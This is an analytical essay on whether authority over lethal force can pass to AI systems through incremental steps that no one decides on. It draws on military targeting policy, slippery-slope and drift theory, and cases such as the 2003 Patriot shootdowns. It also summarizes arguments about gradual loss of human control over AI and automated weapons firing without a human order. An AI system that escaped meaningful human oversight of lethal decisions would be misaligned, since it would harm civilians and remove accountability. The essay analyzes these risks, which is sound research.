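# Can lethal decisions pass to AI systems step by step, with no one deciding that they should?

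## What would it mean for lethal decisions to pass to AI without anyone deciding it?

The handoff thesis is the claim that authority over lethal force can pass from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems bit by bit, through contract terms, deployments and institutional choices that each look reasonable, without any government deciding on the overall transfer. Authority here means the power to make lethal decisions, which are choices about whom or what to attack with potentially deadly force, and whether and when to attack. The rival view is that governments are delegating these decisions to machines deliberately and openly.

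Software already makes some lethal decisions. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 after AI had identified the targets, and describes this as probably the first such killing. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation which found that human operators had sent the drone towards the station and that onboard software then picked the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The thesis is about how an army comes to allow such attacks, which neither example shows.

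### One strike, from sighting to crater

Militaries divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain. American forces use six steps for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about two in the afternoon of April 7, 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike. By three o'clock it had bombed the target, leaving a large crater.

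Finding means noticing a possible target. In Baghdad, a reported sighting was enough. Software can now search hours of drone video or large numbers of intercepted messages and flag possible matches. Fixing means establishing exactly where the target is and whether it is what it seems. An analyst does this by comparing reports, and a program can make the same comparison and suggest an identification. Tracking means keeping the location current while the weapon is on its way, tedious work that software can take over entirely.

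The step confusingly named "target" includes most of what people would ordinarily call the decision. Officers check that the attack would be lawful, weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain, pick a weapon, and get approval from someone with the authority to give it. Software can rank the candidates, propose the weapon, and estimate the harm, leaving the officer only a button to press. The next step, "engage", is the attack itself. In 2003 a crew released the bombs. Today a drone may fly the last stretch by itself, and some weapons can start the attack without a person's approval. Analysts then assess the damage, by eye or with programs that compare images from before and after. Hussein had survived, and American soldiers captured him eight months later.

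Forty-eight minutes of that hour passed before the bomber turned. An air force that wants to strike faster therefore has most to gain from software used before any weapon is involved, which is also the stage where the lethal decision begins. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use a simpler model with four phases (setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing it). They point out that force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. If a program draws up the list from which an officer later picks, part of the choice of whom to attack has been made before the officer sees the list.

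### Weapons that choose, software that advises

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Such a weapon stores a description of what it may hit and strikes when its sensors detect something that fits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2021) noted that whoever launches the weapon does not choose the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike, and may never know them.

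Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave two examples that show how this differs from an ordinary homing missile, in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. In the first, a pilot who believes that an enemy radar is in a certain spot fires a missile, which switches on its seeker after some distance, detects the radar and destroys it. The missile is only semi-autonomous because the pilot picked the target, even though nobody supervises the flight and the radar may be on the roof of a school. In the second, a munition flies to an area and checks one image after another until it recognizes a Russian tank, which it then attacks. Under the directive, an operator may select "specific target groups", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is a general class and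 does not count, so this munition is an autonomous weapon.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one at a time or, if they do, who selected the targets.

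Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the formal approval to a person. According to Blanchard and Bruun, they can point out relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions. The Maven Smart System, for example, is a dashboard that gathers intelligence for senior American commanders, and Horowitz said it may come to offer them increasingly specific courses of action. Such systems are already in wide use, while autonomous weapons are still uncommon. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies something can attack at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it. That person is a real safeguard as long as they are able to disagree. In an interview with Rabechault and Zamora in *'A moral red line'?*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute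 of International Relations, doubted that operators always can, and asked what supervision would keep them from becoming a rubber stamp.

People who write about these systems often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decision and action:

- A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, or at least select each target or target group.
- A person *on the loop* can watch and stop the system, which otherwise attacks by itself.
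- A person *out of the loop* has no part in the attack once the system is running.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches these positions to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is loose because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too, since they can attack without further input even though an operator can interrupt them.

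A weapon's design also doesn't determine its operator's role. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on every attack. The drones are capable of full autonomy, but their settings and operating procedure reportedly keep them semi-autonomous. A military could therefore change the operator's role without buying anything new.

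### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and in mid-2026 the White House ordered a review of the current version. It mainly requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though many people read the directive that way.

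The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. Judgment is also broader than control, since it covers how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon. A commander can therefore satisfy the requirement by studying an area, concluding that an attack there would be lawful and launching a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) concludes that the requirement does not mean that there is a human in the loop.

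The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before they enter service. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming fire, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Each approval is a recorded decision, but it concerns only one weapon. The directive doesn't cover software that is not itself a weapon, which appears to exclude a stand-alone program that only draws up target lists.

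People in the defense establishment often suggest that the requirement is stricter than the directive makes it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (June 2026) quotes an official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". American forces may well work this way today, but the directive does not require it, so the practice could change without anyone changing the directive.

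### Three claims and four explanations

The thesis consists of three claims: the change happens in steps, each step can be justified when someone takes it, and no explicit policy decision covers the whole change. An explicit policy decision here means a recorded choice, made by someone with the authority to make it, about the delegation itself and not only about one purchase or deployment.

Russian jamming kept cutting Ukrainian pilots off from their drones, Horowitz said, and some Ukrainian weapons now carry software that can complete the last kilometer after the signal fails. Suppose an army then lets the drone switch to another vehicle from an approved list if the first has driven off. Later it lets crews launch towards an area where they expect vehicles but have not yet seen any. Each change addresses a real problem, but after the last one the pilot no longer chooses the target. The officer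 who approves that last change will probably compare it with the previous one rather than with the piloted drone the army started with.

The thesis depends mostly on the third claim, that no one made the decision. Evidence for the first two is easy to find, because armies do nearly everything in steps and can nearly always give a reason. A single document in which a defense minister considered whether machines should choose human targets, and said yes, would disprove the thesis for that country.

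The evidence needed also depends on how strong the thesis is. The weak claim is that a handoff can happen this way. A believable mechanism would support that, and a precedent would support it better. The strong claim is that a handoff is happening now in particular armed forces. That requires evidence both that authority has moved and that nobody with the power to decide took up the question. The killings at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia bear on whether authority has moved, but hardly at all on whether anyone with that power took up the question.

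Four explanations could account for a military in which software has come to make lethal decisions.

| Explanation | Who intends the whole change? | What do the records contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Open policy | The government | An explicit policy decision that comes before the practice |
| Deliberate incrementalism | Some officials or commanders, who move in small steps, often to avoid opposition | Separate decisions on purchases and deployments, with the aim left unstated |
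| Drift | Nobody | Separate decisions only |
| Drift with later ratification | Nobody, until the practice exists | Separate decisions, then a formal rule approving the established practice |

Drift and deliberate incrementalism are hard to tell apart from outside. Both can satisfy all three claims and leave much the same records, so only evidence of what people intended would separate them. Open policy and later ratification are hard to distinguish because both end with a signed rule, so the dates matter more than the text. Schneider gave an everyday example of ratification while interviewing Horowitz. An AI coding tool kept asking Schneider for permission to act, and Schneider kept approving. Eventually Schneider looked up how to stop the requests and turned on a setting that accepts everything, making an explicit decision only after the habit of approving had formed.

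More than one of the four can apply at once. One government may have made the choice openly while another drifted into it, and a single army may have settled its policy on missiles years ago but never considered its targeting software.

### Warnings of a slide, and a doubt about the words

*US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes a slide "from which there is no return". Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published it after the Pentagon refused to accept limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its models. Its evidence is mostly of open choices by the defense secretary, though, and these fit deliberate policy at least as well as drift. It also suggests that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement, but the Congressional Research Service still described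 that requirement as in force in late March and again in April. The ICRC (2026) comes closer to describing a handoff that no one decides on when it warns that patterns in the research, development and use of these weapons may become hard to reverse unless states agree on binding rules in time.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano 2026), written by two researchers at the US National Defense University in a personal capacity, gives the fullest account of how the human role might shrink. It starts with software that only analyzes data and makes recommendations, where the person plainly decides. As the software takes over more of the filtering and ranking, the person becomes a supervisor who still holds the authority but has less time to use it and sees only the options the system presents. As autonomy increases further, human influence shifts to the people who design, program and authorize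 the system. Authority is then spread across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who was responsible for a given attack. Meanwhile, users learn to stop questioning a system that performs well. Commanders can also find it harder to assess a strike, since they may learn about its effects through the same data systems that recommended it.

In the second part of the essay, Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy, from assistive software to systems that direct themselves across complex environments, and argue that human judgment shifts between levels but does not vanish. They think the danger grows when people disengage, which more autonomy does not by itself cause. Their remedies include mandatory human checkpoints and auditable decision logs. Their argument rests on general tendencies, without measurements or a worked case, so it supports the weak form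 of the thesis but offers little support for the strong one. They also overstate existing policy by writing that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in every engagement.

Horowitz thinks much of this debate starts from confusion about terms. He told Schneider that nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons", and that the phrase can easily include defensive guns and homing missiles that armed forces have used since the 1980s and that few people want to give up. The law requires human responsibility for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or a drone, and a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does. Schneider objected that this means little if the Pentagon stops following the law. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, not an argument about autonomous weapons in particular.

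The disagreement depends on what counts as making a lethal decision. If it is enough to judge that an attack in an area would be lawful and then send a weapon there, the commander keeps authority however advanced the weapon becomes, and there has been no handoff. If the decision includes choosing the particular vehicle or person, a commander who does not know what the weapon will hit has given away part of the decision. The definition at the head of this section fits the second view because it includes "whom or what". A reader who shares Horowitz's view of command responsibility will see fewer handoffs than one who does not.

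His own worry, however, is about senior leaders. Procedures, training and incentives discipline the soldiers who use weapons, but they do not necessarily apply to senior leaders, who may know little about AI and trust its recommendations too much. A president or defense secretary could come to rely on AI recommendations even if no autonomous weapons were involved.

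## How can steps that each make sense lead to a result nobody chose?

Anyone who thinks lethal decisions can pass to AI systems with no one deciding that they should has to explain how sensible steps can add up to a result nobody chose. The best-known explanation comes from an economist writing about a railway.

In the 1950s a passenger railway line served Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only reliable way to travel in every season. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could, so the line earned too little, and in May 1959 the railway closed it, to the dismay of commuters. In a 1966 article, the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". Each traveler had decided only how to make one trip. Many also valued knowing that there would be a train in a snowstorm, but nobody asked them about that or charged them for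 it. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's general version: if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large decision X that equals a hundred x's, the same consumers would not necessarily have voted for X.

*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applied the idea to government. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared, one small tract at a time. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked. The upper levels of government are supposed to set rules for the lower ones, but a politician finds it easier to rule on a single tract than on a whole coast, and the upper levels often leave the matter to the lower ones by default.

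An army is more like Odum's government than Kahn's market. Kahn's travelers had no common superior, but every officer who approves a new use of software reports to someone, in a chain that ends with a minister or president. Kahn's account alone can't explain why nobody at the top considers whether AI should make lethal decisions. But it does include people at the top who decided a narrower question. The railway's managers made one large decision, to close the line, based on revenue figures, much as a procurement office might judge a targeting program by its price and speed.

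### A dial with a thousand settings

Kahn's travelers were numerous and could not coordinate. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, showed that a single well-informed person can run into the same problem.

The philosopher Quinn imagined someone wearing a device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighboring settings feel the same. Once a week the wearer may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Before each choice he can try out other settings, so he knows how the higher ones feel. The next setting always looks better, because it feels the same and pays more. At 1,000 he has $10 million and would gladly return all of it to end the pain. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up the dial, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such circular preferences intransitive.

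Philosophers disagree about where the wearer goes wrong. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argued in 2012 that the whole pattern of turns is irrational, although no single turn is. The wearer's goal of a reasonably comfortable life is vague, and no single turn of the dial defeats it. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) proposed a stricter test, which compares each turn with the plans the wearer could reasonably have adopted at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. By this test, a turn is a mistake if every reasonable plan would have had him stop before it.

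The same thing can happen to the time an officer has to check a target. In an invented example, an officer starts with ten minutes to review each target that a program proposes. The army then makes fifteen cuts, each removing a fifth of the remaining time.

| Cuts so far | Review time (seconds) | Seconds removed by the latest cut | Targets one officer can review in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | none | 6 |
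| 1 | 480 | 120 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 197 | 49 | 18 |
| 10 | 64 | 16 | 56 |
| 15 | 21 | 5 | 171 |

There is a decent case for every cut, since the software has improved since the last one, the officers have had more practice, and the previous cut did no visible harm. A manager who compares the new review time with the current one always finds it four-fifths as long. The trade-off even appears to improve. The first cut takes two minutes from the review of each target and adds one and a half reviews an hour, while the fifteenth takes five seconds and adds 34. But if someone had proposed at the start to go from ten minutes to 21 seconds, a reduction of more than 96 percent, everyone would have recognized it as a major change.

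A series of cuts to review time is also more dangerous than the steps on Quinn's dial, because one cut can do much more damage than the one before it. Suppose it takes three minutes to find out who else is in a building. The officer still has time for that check after the fifth cut, which leaves 197 seconds, but not after the sixth, which leaves 157. Both cuts are the same percentage, and the manager's comparison doesn't show the difference in damage.

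A limit measured from the starting point would have worked better. If a minister had to approve any cut that took review below half its original length, the fourth cut, to 246 seconds, would have gone to the minister. Philosophers recommend similar remedies for individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who make a plan and stick to it, and people who bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

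### How one step brings on the next

Quinn's wearer has the same reason to turn the dial every week, but in politics an early step often creates the reasons for a later one. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, classifies the ways this happens. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, later serialized the article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He stressed there, in *Slippery Slope June*, that there are many such ways and that most are unrelated to the reasoning by analogy people usually have in mind.

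One way this can happen is that some people dislike a halfway position more than either extreme. Volokh's example in *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) is a ban on marijuana. Some voters would rather keep the drug legal, but once it is banned, they prefer strict enforcement to lax enforcement. Their votes can then help produce a strictly enforced ban that they didn't originally want.

In a hypothetical example, a committee of five officials is choosing between no targeting software, targeting software with thorough human review, and targeting software with quick review.

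| Officials | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skeptics | No software | Quick review | Thorough review |
| Two cautious supporters | Thorough review | No software | Quick review |
| One enthusiast | Quick review | Thorough review | No software |

The two skeptics don't want the army to buy the software, but if it does, they think the worst outcome would be a long queue of known threats that nobody has time to examine. The committee first votes on whether to buy the software with thorough review. The two cautious supporters and the enthusiast vote yes, and the motion passes three to two. A year later there is a queue, and someone proposes quick review. The skeptics now join the enthusiast, and that motion also passes three to two. Everyone has voted sincerely, and the minutes show two ordinary decisions. Yet if the committee had voted at the start between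 software with quick review and no software, it would have rejected the software four to one. The majority's preferences run in a circle, like those of Quinn's wearer, although no individual member's do.

Other mechanisms don't require such an unusual arrangement of opinions. A first step can make the second cheaper. An army that has bought drones able to fly the last kilometer alone has already paid for much of the equipment they would need to switch to a different target vehicle. People also tend to assume that an existing rule has a sound reason behind it, as Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, and this makes them readier to accept the next proposal that rests on the same reason. A general who has accepted "the software identifies vehicles reliably" as grounds for letting a drone finish an attack is more likely to accept it as grounds for letting the drone begin one.

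Someone who fights hard over a small change can also look extreme or petty to colleagues who see only that change, a problem Volokh discusses in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*. An officer at a headquarters who holds up a program over 16 seconds of review time would probably have this problem. A middle position may also fail because it is too much trouble to administer. For example, a rule that gives some targets ten minutes of review and others one, depending on the neighborhood and the quality of the intelligence, requires someone to sort every target before anyone reviews it.

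Volokh doesn't claim that slopes are always bad, or that a first step always leads to a second. *Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts that in 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that its action to keep cigarette machines away from minors put the town on a slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The action on machines may have led to the wider ban, or opinion in the town may have been turning against smoking already and would have produced the ban anyway. Similarly, when one military deployment follows another, the first may not have led to the second.

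### Old rules, new practice

Political scientists have studied how institutions change without anyone formally replacing them. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set out the main patterns in 2005, and James Mahoney and Thelen refined them in 2010. In layering, officials add new rules beside the old ones, and the new rules gradually come to matter more. A ministry might keep its slow approval process for weapons but add a fast track for software, which more and more projects then use. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose. They might stretch an exemption for defending ships to cover attacks on launch sites ashore.

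The third pattern, policy drift, happens when a rule stays the same while circumstances change. Political scientists usually just call this "drift", a narrower sense of the word than a handoff that nobody intended. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year as prices rise, though no legislature has voted to lower it. A requirement for "appropriate" human judgment could weaken in the same way if the pace of fighting rose and officials never said how much judgment was still appropriate. Jacob Hacker, who applied the concept to the American welfare state, pointed out that such change can be deliberate, because politicians who like how a rule's effects are changing can block attempts to update it.

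Mahoney and Thelen also predicted that where opponents can easily veto a formal change, reformers tend to layer new rules on top of the old ones if the old rules leave little room for interpretation. If the old rules leave a lot of room, drift is more likely. Where vetoes are weak and the rules leave a lot of room for interpretation, conversion is more likely. On this theory, drift is likely when a weapons policy is loosely worded and hard to amend.

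Rules only partly determine what people do, however, and two studies of disasters traced this kind of change inside organizations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers examined the damage, decided that the seal still had a safe margin, and flew again. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each time the engineers widened the range that they considered acceptable. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and all seven of the crew died. Some engineers had argued against the launch the night before, but the earlier flights that they and their colleagues had approved counted against their case.

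In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although investigators had suspected them of knowingly breaking rules to keep to the schedule. The standard of acceptable damage had moved a little with each flight, and managers took safe landings as evidence that the new standard was right. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. An army could reason the same way about a target list that had caused no known disaster, and it would have less to go on, because it may never learn whom a strike killed.

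Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organizations, examined a case in which practice moved away from a standard that had not changed. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Written orders said that no aircraft should enter the zone until fighters had searched it, but Army helicopters had long been entering before the search. Their crews were using an identification code meant for flights outside the zone and a different radio frequency from the fighters. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and nobody aboard the radar plane assigned to direct traffic stopped the attack.

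In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook called the cause practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Over the operation's roughly three years, each unit had found ways of working that suited its own tasks. These caused no trouble while the units had little to do with one another. That morning the units suddenly depended on one another, and each assumed the others were still following the original rules.

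People made all the decisions in both cases, so neither is evidence about machines. NASA's engineers documented every new level of acceptable damage, so anyone who read the files in order could have seen the standard change. In the Iraq case, by contrast, the written orders remained reassuring until the day of the shootdown. A directive that requires human judgment is weak evidence of how much judgment people exercise.

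### Why each step looks necessary

An army also has enemies, who may be cutting their own review times. Suppose two rival armies each choose between thorough and quick review. Each would most like to be quick while the other is thorough (4 points), then for both to be thorough (3), then for both to be quick (2), and least like to be thorough while the other is quick (1). If the rival is thorough, an army scores 4 by being quick instead of 3, and if the rival is quick, it scores 2 instead of 1. Both armies therefore choose quick review and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been thorough. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The new speed then becomes normal, and the armies face the same choice about the next cut.

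Rivalry can drive automation even when it is less fierce than people think. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler attributes the American drive towards automation partly to a perception of growing competition with China, in which hesitation looks like weakness. Filler expects that, because of this urgency, systems will enter service before anyone fully understands their limits.

The argument depends heavily on the scores. If quick review leads an army to waste missiles on decoys or hit its own vehicles, a thorough army may do better even against a quick one, and the dilemma disappears. Speed is also worth much more against an incoming missile than against a fixed target such as a building. And a race can lead to a handoff that someone did decide on. A defense minister who considers the whole question and announces that the enemy leaves no choice has still made a decision. Competition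 supports the handoff thesis only when it affects lower-level people who buy and deploy particular systems, and their superiors never consider the combined result.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that competition drives a much larger loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up. They lose the skills to take back the work, and they would lose too much by withdrawing the technology to consider it. A country that removed AI from its armed forces at that point would endanger itself.

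Most of that passage is about the economy. It has only a few sentences on the military and gives no example of an army that has become unable to withdraw. Elsewhere in the same document, Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command and control are increasingly essential to military strength. Their position is consistent, since they recognize that keeping meaningful human control is a hard problem, but the three of them still recommend some of the steps towards the accumulated result they fear.

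*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the idea to whole societies. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarize its argument that as AI is gradually adopted, incentives could lead economies, cultures and states each to stop serving human preferences. Governments have had to take some account of their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Soldiers matter most here because they can refuse an order, and a ruler who needs fewer of them has less to fear from a refusal. An army that adopts AI might therefore lose a check on the use of force without any procurement document recording the loss.

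Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A commander might no longer choose individual targets but still choose where to fight and when to stop. The fifteen cuts in the example would take away the officer's ability to examine a target, but not the government's ability to end the war.

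### Where the argument can fail

A series of small steps often stops or is reversed. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh recounts how the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test was so hard to apply, but then kept it. Connecticut passed a law to protect its tidal wetlands in 1969, near the end of the period that Odum described. The superpowers added nuclear warheads for years before they reversed course. Their treaties limited missile defenses and abolished a whole class of missiles, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

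These examples show that a first step does not make the last one inevitable. They also suggest that stopping requires some way to observe the problem. Legislators could see marshes vanish and inspectors could count missiles, but Fujimoto and Benz note that there is no comparable way to check AI systems for potentially harmful behavior in advance. Stopping is also not always permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two years after *Challenger* and redesigned the joint. It then grew used to pieces of foam striking the shuttles during launch, until foam damage destroyed *Columbia* in 2003 and killed another seven people.

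White's test also casts doubt on the claim that every step is justified. An official who approves the sixth cut to review time can usually foresee that someone will soon propose a seventh for the same reasons. If no sensible plan made at the start would have included both cuts, it is a mistake to consider only the sixth, however good the case for it seems. Supporters of the handoff thesis can answer this objection by saying that the steps look reasonable to the people who take them, which is how they usually put it. But then they can't also say that everyone acted well.

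It is harder to say how much an army official should have foreseen than how much Quinn's wearer should have, because the wearer knows the whole dial and makes every choice himself. Officers change posts every few years, so whoever approves the tenth cut may never have seen a ten-minute review. That officer also could hardly have predicted how good the software would be by then, but has less of an excuse if the earlier approvals are in the file.

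The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz would have questioned the claim that nobody decided. In two articles, published in 1962 and 1963, they argued that people exercise power both by winning open disputes and by keeping disputes from opening. They called the second a nondecision. Suppose a defense minister knows that a debate on machines choosing human targets would be long and unpopular, and so lets the purchases go through one at a time. That minister has made a choice about the whole series of purchases, which makes this a case of deliberate incrementalism. A minister who has never thought about the question has not made a nondecision in this sense, because there was nothing to suppress.

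It is becoming hard to believe that any government could be unaware of the question, because campaigners, the Red Cross and many other governments have been raising it for over a decade. A government that has heard the question and doesn't reply has at least chosen to stay silent, so "nobody decided" is a poor description of what happened at the top. It still hasn't made an explicit policy decision, because there is no recorded choice for a legislature to examine or a later government to reverse.

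Filler argues that when no one seems accountable for what an AI system does, the cause is "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not something inherent in the technology. Leaders may welcome the lack of accountability, because layers of software and procedure let them treat killing as something technically authorized instead of something they did. Filler's model for accountability is the US Navy, which holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was supposed to build a crew that could sail safely without her.

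The usual answer starts with the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. If fifteen officers each approve one cut in review time, none of them removes more than two minutes. Engineers also contribute by improving the software, analysts by reporting that the last cut went well, and a commander by asking for more targets. After the Black Hawk shootdown, a court-martial tried one officer from the radar plane and acquitted him.

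This reply succeeds against the argument that if leaders are to blame for a handoff, they must have decided on it. Filler's captain is responsible for a collision that she slept through, though she didn't decide to have it. An army's leaders could be just as responsible for a handoff that none of them chose, so Filler's word "negligent" is compatible with the handoff thesis, while "deliberate" is not. The reply doesn't excuse anyone, and Thompson didn't intend it to. He held that officials are personally responsible for what they contributed if they could have known what it would lead to and could have acted otherwise. On that view, an officer who approves the fifteenth cut with the other fourteen in the file is responsible for more than that cut's five seconds.

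## Did earlier weapons gain the power to choose targets this way?

Machines have been choosing what to shoot at for more than forty years. Navies put automatic guns on ships around 1980 to stop missiles, and in the 2020s both sides in Ukraine built drones that can pick out targets on their own. Each change came in steps that made sense to the people who took them. The handoff thesis depends on whether anyone in authority also considered whether machines should choose targets. In both cases some people did, though not at every step.

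### Seconds to stop a missile

In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with guided missiles. Other navies had to work out how to survive such an attack. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces automated air defense to the 1960s, when existing weapons seemed too slow to stop missiles flying low over the sea.

A missile flying five meters above the waves stays below the horizon of a radar mounted 20 meters up until it is about 28 kilometers away. At 300 meters a second, a little under the speed of sound, it then arrives in about 90 seconds. A missile three times as fast arrives in about 30 seconds. The American Phalanx gun is a ship's last defense against such missiles. If it opens fire at two kilometers, it has less than seven seconds to stop the slower missile and just over two to stop the faster one. A sailor who needed five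 of those seconds to read a screen and press a button would leave the gun less than two seconds to stop the slower missile and no time to stop the faster one.

Once the crew switches Phalanx to automatic, its radar searches for objects, a computer uses their speed and course to identify threats, and the gun fires. The crew can stop it. The system can't distinguish friend from foe. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate locked on to the strips, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*.

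The US Navy tried a prototype at sea in 1973, asked for improvements, tested the gun again in 1977 and approved production in 1978. Everyone involved must have known that the gun fired without an order, because that was what the Navy was paying for. But the approval covered only a short-range gun for use against things flying fast towards a ship, which are very likely to be missiles.

Aegis, which entered service in 1983, extended automatic fire to a warship's long-range missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, describes the system in *Army of None* (2018). The captain approves rules in advance for which kinds of radar contact the system may attack. The crew then chooses how much control to give it, from manual operation up to a setting in which it fires at whatever matches the rules unless someone intervenes. The captain doesn't choose each target,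 but anyone who writes such rules has to consider directly, at least for one ship, what the system should shoot at by itself.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army built the ground-based Patriot system to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to ballistic missiles, which leave much less time to respond. Patriot's software sorts radar contacts into categories, and the category affects how quickly the crew has to act. In automatic mode the system can launch by itself. Otherwise an operator authorizes each launch.

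On March 23, 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this category were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early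 and trust the system.

Two days later, a Patriot radar was tracking an American F-16 when the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, an officer had ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

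In the first shootdown, a person approved the launch with too little information to refuse it, and in the second, according to Scharre, nobody ordered a launch. Both happened because the software classified an aircraft as a missile, and the procedures for missiles left little time to notice the mistake.

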